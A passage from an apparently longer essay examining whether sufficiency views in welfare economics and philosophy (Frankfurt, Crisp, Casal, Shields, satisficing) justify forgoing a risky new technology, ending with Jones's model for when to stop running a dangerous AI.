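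He suspected that the earlier plateau came from the yes-or-no questions. In the studies that found it, over 70 per cent of responses from even the poorest group were already at the top of the scale for positive feelings, as were well above 80 per cent of those from high earners, so most high earners had no way to report becoming happier. His own sample was not representative, although its incomes closely matched the census.

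The two sides then reanalysed the smartphone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They compared people at the same position in the range of happiness across different incomes, not just the averages. At the 15th percentile, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. In the middle of the range, it rose at a steady rate throughout. At the 85th percentile, it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

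Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that beyond an income of $100,000, money may no longer relieve the miseries that remain, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. That threshold would apply to about a fifth of people, so it would be little use for showing that a whole society has enough.

Even this narrower threshold is in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the three took the $100,000 figure from the earlier study rather than estimating it from the smartphone data. They then split the smartphone data at that income and compared the two parts, using a method that allowed happiness to jump at the dividing line. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, he found no clear flattening below $200,000, and few respondents had incomes above that.

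Few surveys include enough rich people to settle whether happiness keeps rising at the highest levels of income and wealth. Killingsworth tried to fill this gap in *Money and Happiness* (2024) by comparing 33,269 Americans of varied incomes with two wealthy groups of 49 and 2,129 people. The wealthy were substantially happier. However, *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* lists several analyses of American and German surveys that found no relation between income and daily happiness.

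A defender of sufficiency may do better to argue that income has only a small effect on mood. In the smartphone data, the typical person with a household income of $250,000 was only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than the typical person with $15,000. In the 2010 study, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache. If these differences are close to the effect of money itself, a society would be foolish to accept a large risk for more income, even if mood never stops improving as income rises. But people care about more than mood, and income is more strongly linked to satisfaction.

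### When everyone's income rises

Almost all of this evidence compares richer people with poorer people at a single point in time. A powerful new technology might instead raise most people's incomes together, and Easterlin originally found that this does not make them happier.

Easterlin and O'Connor, in *The Easterlin Paradox*, give social comparison as the main reason for the paradox. People with higher incomes are happier because they compare themselves with others who have less, and when all incomes rise, the comparison stays the same. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, tested a similar idea with 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. They found that both absolute income and income relative to others reduced negative emotion, but only relative income improved positive emotion. Raising everyone's income might therefore relieve distress, but much of money's effect on positive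 emotion would still depend on having more than other people.

Economists still disagree about whether wellbeing rises over time as countries' economies grow. Stevenson, Wolfers and a colleague found that it does. Easterlin replied in *Paradox Lost?* (2016) that his critics had mistaken booms and recessions for long-term trends. *Economic development and emotional well-being* follows 33 European countries and reports that both life satisfaction and daily emotions were linked to GDP within countries over time, though it does not claim that growth caused the improvement. An August 2026 review, also called *The Easterlin Paradox*, concludes that long-run growth and long-run changes in happiness do not meaningfully correlate, even in less developed countries.

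If the review is right, its conclusion is broader than the sufficiency argument needs. As Stevenson and Wolfers note, Easterlin doubted that national growth raises happiness at *any* income level, not just above a certain threshold. A defender who relies on this would have to say the same about growth in Malawi. Most would prefer a result that separates rich countries from poor ones.

Oparina and colleagues studied how income affects happiness, using data on over 150 countries from 2009 to 2019 and accounting for social conditions such as health and social support. In low-income countries, income raised happiness, both between countries and over time. In rich countries it had no significant independent effect, and the result for middle-income countries was mixed.

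This is the best recent support for the post-growth claim that income matters little once needs are met, but it covers only income's independent effect. Money pays for hospitals, so holding health constant excludes one way income could improve a life. The result suggests that a rich country gains little from extra income that leaves its people's health and relationships unchanged. It doesn't show that the country has enough health, and a technology that cured a common disease could raise wellbeing even if it added nothing to household incomes.

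Another problem with using reported wellbeing to measure enough is that it depends on people's expectations. On Cantril's ladder, people define the top themselves, so if they come to expect more, they may give the same or a lower rating even after their lives improve. Someone with very low expectations may report being satisfied while lacking things most people consider essential.

### Needs, capabilities and the good life

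Needs and capabilities do not depend on how satisfied people feel. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which focuses on what people are able to do and be. Nussbaum listed ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and control over one's environment, and argued that a just society must bring every citizen up to a threshold level of each.

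A list like this makes premise 2 much more demanding. A country could meet the thresholds for nutrition and schooling but miss the separate one for political participation, and a surplus of one capability would not make up for the lack of another. The list also clarifies the role of technology. More computing power might help researchers treat disease, but it is hard to see how it would give people friendships or the right to vote.

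The most direct attempt to define enough is *How Much Is Enough?* (2012) by Robert Skidelsky, an economic historian and Keynes's biographer, and his son Edward, a philosopher. They ask why the short working week Keynes predicted never arrived, and blame an economic system that intensifies people's desire for more. They name seven basic goods that make up a good life: health, security, respect, personality, harmony with nature, friendship and leisure. By "personality" they mean the ability to form and carry out one's own plan of life. They don't think happiness surveys can settle what counts as enough.

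The Skidelskys use four tests to choose their basic goods. A basic good must be valued across cultures, it must be worth having for its own sake, it must not be merely part of another good, and lacking it must be a serious loss. Income fails the second test because it is only a means. The Skidelskys want the state to make the basic goods easier to attain, for example through a basic income, and to restrain the pressure to consume.

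The Skidelskys' threshold, unlike Keynes's, does not depend on when people choose to stop working. In their view, people can have enough and still want more, because wanting something does not show that they need it. But anyone who uses this threshold has to defend its list of goods. Richard Posner, an American judge, disputed the place of leisure on the list in his review for The New York Times and doubted that more leisure would make people better off. A government that adopted the list would favour one idea of a good life over others, and citizens who value achievement or discovery above leisure could fairly ask why these are missing.

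Several of the seven goods also don't require more technology and aren't obviously harmed by it. People had friends in 1400 and in 1900, for example. Health is different because what counts as good health has changed so much, and it accounts for most of the difficulty in setting any fixed threshold.

### The Doughnut and the cost of a decent life

In *Doughnut Economics* (2017), Raworth draws human needs and ecological limits as the two rings of a doughnut. The inner ring is a social foundation of twelve essentials, such as food, water, housing, education and political voice. The outer ring is an ecological ceiling of nine planetary boundaries, including climate change and the loss of biodiversity. Raworth argues that humanity should aim to live between the rings, but O'Neill and colleagues report that people have crossed seven of the nine boundaries. They would also use the Doughnut to guide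 the development of AI.

Only the Doughnut's inner ring, the foundation, is a threshold of enough. The outer ring, the ceiling, marks the point at which people damage the systems they live on. An argument for restraint based on the ceiling is therefore an argument about danger, and it would lose its force if a technology provided more goods with less pollution. A society between the rings could also go on inventing things as long as it left nobody below the foundation and stayed under the ceiling.

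Researchers have tried to work out whether everyone could fit between the rings by adding up the energy and materials that a decent life requires. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins et al., 2020) starts with a list of goods and services for each person, including about 15 square metres of living space, a comfortable indoor temperature, adequate food, clean water, roughly 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, a phone, and access to health care and education. It then estimates the energy needed to provide all this with very efficient technology.

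"Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy" (2020) estimated that a decent standard of living would require about 15 gigajoules of final energy (energy in the form users receive it, such as electricity or petrol) per person per year. For the whole world in 2050, this comes to roughly 149 exajoules. That is over 60 per cent less than the world used when the paper was published, and about the level of the 1960s, when the population was a third of that projected for 2050.

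Hickel and Sullivan (2024) draw on this kind of research in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* to argue that the world doesn't need to make every country as rich as today's high-income ones. They estimate that decent living standards for 8.5 billion people would take about 30 per cent of the energy and materials the world already uses. The rest could go towards further consumption, science and public amenities.

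These figures support the second half of premise 2, that people can reach the threshold without a new technology, by showing that this is physically possible under strict assumptions. Both results depend on resources going to basic provision for everyone before luxuries for a few. The low energy figure also depends on every country building very efficient housing, transport and appliances. That would be an enormous construction programme, and it would rely on decades of earlier innovation. People in the 1960s used about the same total energy but could not have provided this life for ten billion people with it.

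The economist Branko Milanovic objects to degrowth in general because, if world output stays level while the poor catch up, most people in rich countries must accept much lower incomes, and he doesn't believe they will. The same objection applies here. Hickel and Sullivan can answer that public services would replace part of what people now buy, and that production that is less necessary would shrink first. But a household that lost half its living space might not be persuaded, even if 15 square metres per person is enough for health and comfort.

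That disagreement is about how much the list should allow each person. A critic could add more space, travel and medical research, and the total would rise. People can calculate the total for any standard, but they have to choose the standard first.

### Whether the threshold stays put

Even if people agree on a standard, it may no longer seem enough in fifty years. In 1900, a lawyer's family in an English or American city might have had two servants and a solid house with coal fires. They might have eaten meat every day, owned a piano, taken the train to the seaside and been able to pay for a doctor. If asked whether they had enough, they would probably have said yes.

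They would not have missed a washing machine, because the servants did the laundry. The servants might have answered differently, so the question should go to everyone in the household. They would hardly have missed a car, because their city was built for people without one. But in both countries more than one baby in ten died before its first birthday, and a good income gave only partial protection. If one of the children had developed type 1 diabetes, the doctor could have done almost nothing, because insulin treatment did not begin until 1922. Penicillin did not come into wide use until the 1940s.

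The household's idea of enough would have moved for several reasons, and they have different consequences for the sufficiency argument.

One is adaptation, in which people get used to an improvement and begin to expect it. *Economic growth and the human lot* calls this a hedonic treadmill: growth makes people happier but also raises their aspirations, which makes them less happy. If the lawyer's grandchildren feel deprived without central heating, they may be no more content than he was with his coal fires. This rising threshold makes it harder to define enough as satisfaction, but it is also a reason not to run risks for the next improvement, since people will soon take that for granted too.

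The lawyer may also want a larger house than his neighbours. That is one of Keynes's relative needs, and a defender of the sufficiency argument can reasonably leave it out of the threshold, as the Skidelskys do.

Sen's *Poor, Relatively Speaking* (1983) argues that a threshold can stay fixed in terms of capabilities while the goods needed to reach it change with what other people use. Being able to take part in the life of one's community is the same capability in every period, but once shops, employers and friends all rely on the telephone, a family needs one to do things it could do without one in 1900. A society that stopped developing new technologies would not face this particular pressure to acquire more goods, because people would not be reorganising their lives around new devices.

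New treatments are a much harder case for the sufficiency argument. The parents of a diabetic child in 1900 wanted their child to live, with no prompting from advertising or jealous neighbours, but no effective treatment existed. If the threshold is that children survive to adulthood, the family had not reached it, even if they would have called themselves comfortable. A defender of the argument can accept this and say that rich countries have reached the threshold since.

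The same reasoning applies to the present, though. People today don't want their parents to develop dementia, and no treatment can yet reliably prevent it. Nussbaum's first capability is to live to the end of a life of "normal length", so the threshold depends on what "normal" means. If it means the lifespan people can expect in their own time, a much shorter life was enough in 1900, but if it means what medicine could one day provide, nobody has enough yet.

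Defenders could set the threshold at today's level and give a reason for it, as the reversal test requires. Or they could leave health out of the claim that people have enough, and argue that doctors can keep improving health without the dangerous technology. The discovery of insulin supports this second argument, since the researchers worked with dogs and extracts of animal pancreas and put nobody outside the laboratory at risk. Chemotherapy supports it less well, because doctors learned about the effects of nitrogen mustard, one of the first drugs used against cancer, through research on chemical weapons.

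## Why benefits above a threshold might count for less

Defenders of sufficiency have to explain why gains above their threshold should count for less than gains below it. Diminishing marginal utility is part of the explanation, but on a logarithmic utility curve there is no point at which gains stop mattering. Some moral philosophers offer another explanation, that a benefit to someone who already has enough has a weaker claim on others than an equal benefit to someone who does not. Most of their work is about how a society should distribute its goods. With a dangerous technology, a society must also decide how much risk to accept, so these principles need some adapting before they can support restraint.

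### Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave sufficientarianism its modern form in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He argued that what matters morally is that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same income and wealth. If everyone had enough, he wrote, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others".

In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to live, but there are only 40 units. If the medicine were divided equally, everyone would get four units and die, while giving five units each to eight people would save eight. An equal distribution can therefore be the worst one, and a benefit that leaves someone below the threshold may do them no good. The example is persuasive because survival has a threshold. Income is different, since a household with four fifths of a decent income is far better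 off than one with nothing.

Frankfurt also doubted that the utility of money always diminishes. People who have saved for years to buy something may get more from the last £100 than from the first, because the last £100 completes the purchase.

By his definition, people have enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with having no more than they have. This standard is well above the minimum for survival. They may still be unhappy, but more money would not cure it. They need not refuse extra money that comes easily, but they have no active interest in getting it.

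A person like this has little reason to risk their life for a higher income, so the definition suits premise 4 (that gains beyond the threshold do not justify the risk) quite well. But it only covers money, and someone can be content with their income and still badly want a cure for their illness.

### Crisp's threshold of compassion

Another argument for a threshold starts from a criticism of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp, 2003) takes its account of the view from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who proposed it as an alternative to equality. Someone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to prefer a world where everyone's welfare is 9 to one where half the people are at 99 and half at 100. A prioritarian has no such reason, because lowering everyone to 9 benefits nobody.

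Prioritarianism is different from diminishing marginal utility, though the two are easy to confuse. Even if £1,000 gave a rich person and a poor person the same amount of wellbeing, a prioritarian would think the poor person's gain mattered more.

Crisp tests the view with numbers. Suppose that raising someone's welfare from 1 to 2 has a moral value of 100, raising it from 2 to 3 has a value of 99, and so on down to 1 for the last step. Ten people are at level 1 and in pain, while 15,000 are at level 98. Raising each of the ten by 50 points has a total value of 37,750. Giving each of the 15,000 a very good chocolate, which raises their welfare by one point, has a total value of 45,000, so on these weights we should hand out the chocolates.

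Crisp finds this unacceptable. The same problem arises in decisions about technology, where enough small improvements for comfortable people could outweigh a serious harm to a few.

One repair could be to give less weight to numbers when the people are well off. Crisp answers with his Beverly Hills case, in which we can give fine wine either to ten people at welfare level 80 or to 10,000 people at level 90. Under a rule that discounts numbers heavily enough to avoid the chocolates result, we might have to give the wine to the ten, which he thinks is somewhat absurd. He sees no reason to favour the people at 80 even if the groups were the same size. He concludes that priority for the worse off stops at some level of welfare.

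Crisp explains why priority stops at the threshold by imagining an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people who are badly off. Compassion responds to a lack, so it ends when someone has enough. His compassion principle gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits for people below the threshold and no priority to anyone above it. Below the threshold, a benefit matters more the worse off the recipients are, the more of them it reaches and the larger it is.

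Absolute priority is a very strong requirement. In one of Crisp's cases, the threshold is 25, and we can either raise one person from 22 to 24 or raise any number of people from 26 to 100. Under his principle, we should help the one person, even though they would still not have enough.

Crisp leaves open how to weigh benefits above the threshold, but he calls utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare and prefers the larger total, "one plausible view". If utilitarianism applied there, gains above the threshold would keep their full value unless they conflicted with the needs of someone below it.

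A risk of extinction creates that conflict. Crisp's intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough for any being. Most people alive today are younger than eighty, so a disaster that killed them would leave them below the threshold. If avoiding that has absolute priority, no amount of extra comfort for people who already have enough could justify the risk.

Absolute priority for people below the threshold forbids too much. If the audience already has enough, it would forbid building a concert hall, because there is a small chance that a young worker will die during construction. Crisp's article does not discuss probabilities, so a defender who relies on it would have to say how small a chance of pushing someone below the threshold may be ignored. The answer would largely determine which projects the argument rules out.

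The Beverly Hills case itself is also open to doubt. Larry Temkin's reply, *Egalitarianism defended* (2003), points out that the case threatens egalitarianism as well as prioritarianism, and tries to defend both against it. The choice of wine as the benefit may also influence readers. Suppose we could instead give five more healthy years either to people who would otherwise die at 80 or to people who would otherwise die at 90. Many readers would probably favour the first group, although by Crisp's standard both groups have had enough.

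Crisp is unsure where the threshold lies. He asks whether a spectator who knew of trillions of beings with much better lives elsewhere in the universe would set it higher, and says it is hard to know how to answer. A technology that might give humans such lives would raise the same question.

### What restraint needs from sufficientarianism

In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), the philosopher Paula Casal split sufficientarianism into two claims that people can accept or reject separately. As quoted in *Why not More Equality?*, her positive thesis stresses "the importance of people living above a certain threshold", and her negative thesis denies "the relevance of certain additional distributive requirements", such as equality and priority.

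The positive thesis alone does not support much restraint. Someone may think it urgent that everyone reach the threshold and also think that going well beyond it is worth a considerable risk. Once everyone has enough, the positive thesis still gives a reason not to let them fall back. But unless that reason has absolute priority, large enough gains above the threshold will outweigh it if they keep their full value. So a defender of restraint must also claim that gains above the threshold count for less.

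The negative thesis is only that, above the threshold, it no longer matters who gets the benefits. A utilitarian could agree with that and still want as many benefits as possible. A defender of restraint has to go further and say that benefits above the threshold carry little or no weight against the danger.

If gains above the threshold count for nothing, rather than just for less, it is hard to see why losses above it should count. There would then be no objection to a technology that made everyone's life duller but left them all with enough. McKibben could not accept that, since he objects to a loss of meaning among people who are comfortable.

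*Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (Casal 2024) describes a real dispute of this kind. Gro Harlem Brundtland became an environmental hero for saying that people should meet their present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. She later supported Norwegian whaling and saw no inconsistency, because enough whales would survive. Casal points out that future people may also be able to meet their needs without any whales. If only needs matter, neither people's enjoyment of whales nor the whales' own interests can count against the hunt.

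Casal responds by changing what follows when everyone has enough. Under the view she calls Conservative Sufficiency, people may use natural resources as they like once they have left enough for everyone else, and nobody can demand equality as well. Under Conservationist Sufficiency, which she defends, further environmental damage is no longer justified once everyone has enough. This is probably the closest the philosophical literature comes to a sufficiency argument for restraint.

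She supports it with a distinction between two kinds of right. A claim right to food means that others have a duty to provide it or not to withhold it, while a liberty right to take food means only that the person has no duty to refrain from taking it. Thomas Aquinas thought that a starving man had both, so he could take another person's bread without stealing. Casal argues that people's needs similarly release them from a duty to respect the environment and other species until they have enough.

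On this account, gains above the threshold can be real, but they do not excuse harming others. Someone who accepts the account does not need to show that people stop getting happier as they get richer.

Casal writes about pollution, extinct species and climate change, but her argument seems to extend fairly to the risks of a new technology, because exposing people to a risk of death also normally needs a justification. However, the whales get nothing from whaling, whereas people who face the risks of a new technology may also share its benefits and may agree to the risks. Her argument applies most clearly where those who bear the risk have not agreed to it and get little in return.

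She also distinguishes how strict the limit could be:

- The maximal version would, once people have enough, permit seriously damaging activities only for compelling reasons and in the least damaging way.
- The minimal version forbids further damage only until people have protected enough of the natural world.
- The moderate version weighs further damage against the reasons for it after that point, and demands a better justification as a resource becomes scarcer.

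None of these bans technology. Casal welcomes inventions that help to preserve nature, and would allow temporary, targeted spending beyond the limit to develop them. But she thinks it is too risky to rely on technologies that do not exist yet, partly because people have usually consumed more when an invention saved resources.

She finds earlier support in John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. In 1848, Mill doubted that machines had yet lightened anyone's daily work. He recommended a stationary state, with a constant population and stock of capital, in which "while no one is poor, no one desires to be richer". He expected invention to continue there and give people more leisure. Rawls thought each generation should save until society could support just institutions, after which net saving could fall to zero. Great wealth beyond that would be "a meaningless distraction at best". Both men give reasons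 to stop pursuing more wealth, but these would not apply to a technology whose main benefit was leisure or better health.

Limitarianism is a related view about wealth. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, argues that nobody should have more than a certain amount, partly because money beyond what a person needs to flourish has little or no moral value for its owner. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* gives reasons for sufficientarians to accept such a limit too. If Robeyns is right about the value of surplus wealth, that supports premise 4 for technologies that would mainly enrich people who are already rich. Casal's view, by contrast, does not limit anyone's income. It lets people spend as much as they like on yoga, but not on activities that pollute.

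### Objections to the negative thesis

Casal's 2007 article is best known for criticising the negative thesis. According to Farrelly's *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), Casal concludes that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them.

A central complaint is that the negative thesis ignores unfairness among people who have enough. Suppose everyone in a country has enough, and the government pays for flood defences by taxing people just above the threshold while exempting billionaires. If the tax pushes nobody below the threshold, the negative thesis gives no grounds for objecting.

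The complaint also applies to new technologies. If all the profits went to a few owners while everyone else stayed just above the threshold, a strict sufficientarian would see no injustice. In *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, Deveaux (2017) thinks that research on the harms of inequality is a reason to reconsider Frankfurt's claim that economic inequality is morally innocent. She cites research including an OECD warning that rising inequality reduces social mobility and endangers growth and stability. A sufficientarian can answer that inequality is bad when it pushes people below the threshold, for example by leaving them without political influence. That answer works only if the threshold covers political influence.

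Moving the threshold does not remove the difficulty. If it is low, say at basic needs, the negative thesis implies that the gap between people who barely manage and people with private jets doesn't matter. If it is high, the gap above it matters less, but most people do not have enough, and the positive thesis makes it especially urgent to help people who are already fairly comfortable. A defender of restraint faces the same choice. A low threshold makes premise 2, that people have enough or can get it without the technology, easier to defend and premise 4 harder, while a high threshold does the reverse.

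Sufficiency views also face a problem concerning future generations. Casal (2024) notes that everyone can have enough even if opportunities are very unequal between generations and continually decline. Earlier generations could also use up everything that later people might have enjoyed beyond the minimum.

Karl Widerquist raises another objection in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, this time to giving absolute priority to people below the threshold. He argues that rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below it, and that bringing harder and harder cases up to the minimum would absorb everything a society could otherwise spend on anyone else, so the minimum would become a maximum. Absolute priority may also weaken the case for restraint, because it gives a society a strong reason to develop any technology that might cure its rarest illnesses.

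### Shields's weaker claim

Liam Shields's version of sufficientarianism avoids most of these objections by replacing the negative thesis with the shift thesis. According to this thesis, our reasons to benefit people weaken as those people become better off. The rate of weakening changes suddenly at the threshold, but the reasons do not disappear. Timmer (2021) accordingly defines sufficientarianism as the positive thesis combined with either the negative thesis or the shift thesis.

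Shields can therefore agree that the tax on the merely comfortable is unfair. *Why not More Equality?* describes him as agnostic about inequality above the threshold rather than indifferent to it. His view allows other principles to determine whether such inequality is unfair.

The shift thesis still lowers the risk worth taking. Return to the example in which a technology would raise everyone's wellbeing from 100 to 110, with extinction counted as 0, and put the threshold at 100. The break-even risk depends on how much weight the extra ten points receive:

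| Weight of gains above the threshold | Value of success | Break-even risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 110 | 9.1 per cent |
| Half | 105 | 4.8 per cent |
| One tenth | 101 | 1.0 per cent |
| None | 100 | 0 |

The bottom row represents the claim that further gains are worthless. Shields's claim is compatible with any of the smaller weights in the rows above, and he does not specify one. Adopting the shift thesis therefore makes the argument's premise more plausible but its conclusion less definite. For example, at a weight of one tenth, a technology with a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction would still be worth developing.

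A prioritarian, who gives priority to the worse off, can reach similar numbers without a threshold, for example by valuing each life at the square root of its wellbeing. Success is then worth about 10.49 and present life 10, so the break-even risk is 4.7 per cent. This rule does not treat 100 as special, and would justify the same risk for a rise from 90 to 99, since both are increases of a tenth. Nick Bostrom uses a prioritarian weighting in a model of when to develop superintelligence, where it favours those who are worst off now.

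To justify a sudden change at the threshold, a sufficientarian has to say what kind of reason for benefiting people stops applying there. Crisp proposes compassion. Casal (2024) prefers the prevention of harm, and gives the example of feeding a starving stranger. Once the stranger has had enough food, more food cannot help, although friendship or interesting work might. If such needs can be fully met but wellbeing in general has no natural limit, thresholds are easier to defend for particular needs, such as food and shelter, than for wellbeing as a whole.

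### A gamble with a hundred people

The following example is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose that 90 out of 100 people have enough, and that a new technology has a 95 per cent chance of leaving everyone above the threshold and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. If these people want to maximise the expected number who have enough, they should go ahead, because the expected number is 0.95 × 100 = 95 if they do and 90 if they hold back. If 96 of them already had enough, they should hold back, because that would keep the number at 96.

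To generalise, let *n* be the number of people, *k* the number who already have enough and *r* the risk that everyone dies. Going ahead is better when

(1 − *r*)*n* > *k*, which is the same as *r* < 1 − *k*/*n*

The right-hand side is the share of people who lack enough. Under this rule, the gamble is worth taking exactly when the risk is smaller than that share. When everyone has enough, no risk is acceptable, because gains above the threshold count for nothing.

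The rule follows the reasoning of Frankfurt's medicine example, where the best available outcome was for eight people out of ten to have enough. But it has alarming implications in a poor world. If two billion out of eight billion people lacked enough, the rule would permit any risk of extinction below 25 per cent.

The rule does so because it counts a person slightly below the threshold as zero, the same as a dead person. The ten people in the example may value their lives, and they would die too. A more sensible rule would count how far each person falls short. Suppose the threshold is 25, the ten people are at 20 and death counts as 0. If the group holds back, the total shortfall is 10 × 5 = 50. If it goes ahead, there is a 5 per cent chance of a shortfall of 100 × 25 = 2,500, so the expected shortfall is 125. By this measure the group should hold back, and the break-even risk is 2 per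 cent. It would be 10 per cent, as on the original rule, only if the ten people's lives were no better than being dead.

Both calculations leave out a good deal:

- They give no value to improvements above the threshold, which Shields and most utilitarians would count.
- They ignore who bears the risk. The 90 people with enough face a 5 per cent chance of death and get nothing that the rule counts as a benefit, and nobody has asked for their consent.
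- They assume that only the technology can help. If taxes and existing medicine could lift six of the ten people over the threshold, holding back would give 96, and even the original rule would reject the gamble.
- They treat a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of five people. Extinction would also prevent future lives, and whether people not yet born have a claim on us is a separate question.
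- They assume that holding back is safe.

In practice, no one would know that the risk was 5 per cent either. Rawls offered a rule for situations like this, called maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As Casal (2024) explains, he favoured it only if people cannot predict the probabilities, the worst outcome under that option is satisfactory and the alternatives are intolerable. These conditions are very close to a sufficiency argument, because holding back guarantees a satisfactory life and going ahead might lead to extinction.

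In the example, though, only 90 of the 100 people have a satisfactory life. For the other ten, the worst outcome of holding back is the unsatisfactory life they already have. So under Rawls's conditions, maximin supports restraint only where premise 2 is true.

Casal also describes a rule for cases where every option could end in disaster, which is to choose the option most likely to avoid any disaster. Suppose holding back carried a 6 per cent risk of collapse and developing the technology carried a 5 per cent risk of extinction. Following this rule would mean developing the technology, even though extinction is worse than a collapse from which people might recover.

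### Satisficing

A society might also decline a technology because its present situation is good enough, without claiming that further gains matter less. This would be satisficing, which began as a description of how people with limited information make choices. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people and organisations cannot choose in the way standard economic theory required, because they do not know all their options, cannot foresee all the consequences and could not do the calculations if they did.

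Simon suggested that people set a level of aspiration, examine options one at a time and take the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for instance, may decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that meets it. The seller's aspirations rise if good offers are easy to find and fall if they are scarce.

On this account, the reason to stop is that looking further takes time and effort. A seller who knew that another buyer would pay £20,000 more tomorrow would normally wait. Simon's rule can support restraint when research is itself dangerous, because searching for something better could then do great harm. But someone who maximises expected value would take that harm into account too. The rule is more useful when nobody can estimate the risks and benefits well enough to compare them, which is often the case with a new technology. Even then, it is a weak basis for a permanent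 limit, because aspirations rise when better options appear.

Michael Slote turned satisficing into a moral view in *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984). Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and most think people should always produce the best result they can. Slote thought that a good enough result can be morally acceptable even when a better one is available. In one of his examples, a poor family's car breaks down outside a hotel. The manager goes through the list of empty cabins until she finds a suitable one, and lets the family have it free. She doesn't check whether there is a better one, and Slote thought she acted well.

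In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley objected that satisficing views permit people to prevent a better outcome for no reason. Suppose a harmless process is about to raise everyone's wellbeing from 100 to 120, and 100 is good enough. Someone presses a button to stop it, which takes a little effort and benefits nobody. A simple satisficing rule permits this because the result is still good enough, but it seems clearly wrong.

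The objection would defeat an argument for refusing a technology that everyone knew to be safe and beneficial. It has less force against a sufficiency argument, because the risk gives people a reason to hold back. A defender could amend the rule so that people may settle for good enough only when doing better would burden or endanger someone. The amended rule would still allow the hotel manager's choice, since a longer search takes time, but it would rule out the choice of the person who pressed the button.

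An amended rule still permits restraint without requiring it. In the original example with a 5 per cent risk of extinction, going ahead had an expected value of 104.5 and holding back had an expected value of 100, so someone who maximises expected value must go ahead. If anything above 95 is good enough, a satisficer may do either. To make restraint a duty, the satisficer would have to require every serious possible outcome to be good enough, not just the average. Going ahead would then fail because one of its outcomes is extinction. This stricter rule would also prohibit many ordinary activities unless it specified which risks are too small to count.

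A permission to stop is enough for a company that wants to abandon a research programme or a country that wants to do without its benefits, and it answers critics who say that stopping is wrong because the world could be better. But it gives the company or country no right to stop anyone else. Someone who wants a ban has to show that others have a duty to stop because carrying on wrongs people, for instance by exposing them to a serious risk they have not accepted. Casal's argument about rights fits this case best, because a developer who already has enough cannot use need as an excuse. A developer working on a cure for people below the threshold still can, at least if there is no safer way to help them.

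## A formula for when to stop

Shields says that gains above the threshold count for less, but doesn't say how much less. Economists can estimate this from people's choices about safety, which show how much money they would give up for a longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses such estimates to work out when a society should stop running a dangerous AI. His stopping point comes from diminishing marginal utility alone and doesn't assume that anyone has enough. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, began with some rough calculations whose result surprised him, according to SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*. The working paper later became an article in *American Economic Review: Insights*, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.

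### The rule

Suppose that an AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate *g* while it runs, and that each year of running it carries a risk *δ* of killing everyone. People choose the number of years, *T*. If they start with consumption *c*₀, they end with *c* = *c*₀e^(*gT*), and humanity survives with probability e^(−*δT*). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones treats all the growth and all the danger as arriving at once, after which the survivors consume *c* for ever. Expected welfare is then

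e^(−*δT*) × (*N*/*ρ*) × *u*(*c*)

where *N* is the population, *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future, and *u*(*c*) is the utility of a year lived at consumption *c*. Being dead has a utility of 0.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction *g*, but adds a chance *δ* of losing everything. To compare the two, Jones needs the value of a year of life, which he defines as

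*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) *c*)

Here *u*′(*c*) is the marginal utility of consumption. Dividing by it converts utility into money, and dividing by *c* expresses the result in years of consumption. If *v* is 6, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year.

People should keep the AI running as long as the cost, *δv*(*c*), is smaller than the gain, *g*. They should stop when

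*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*

The population and the discount rate affect both sides equally, so they cancel out.

Jones estimates today's *v* from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies use as the value of preventing one death. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per remaining year of life. The average American consumed about $40,000 a year, so *v* is about 6.

How fast *v* rises with consumption depends on gamma (γ), the number that says how fast marginal utility falls. Jones uses the standard formula

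*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

or *u*(*c*) = *ū* + ln(*c*) when γ is 1. He sets the constant *ū* so that *v* equals 6 today. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so utility approaches *ū* but never exceeds it. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit.

### The example worked through

Jones assumes that the AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, so *g*/*δ* is 10. With γ = 2 and today's consumption counted as 1, the formula for the value of a year becomes *v*(*c*) = *ūc* − 1. For this to equal 6 today, *ū* must be 7, so *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1. The calculation then runs as follows:

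1. At the start, another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption and costs 1 per cent of 6, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption. People should go ahead.
2. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more, and they should stop when 7*c* − 1 = 10. At that point *c* = 11/7, so consumption has risen by a factor of 1.57.
3. At 10 per cent a year, this takes ln(1.57)/0.10, or about 4.5 years.
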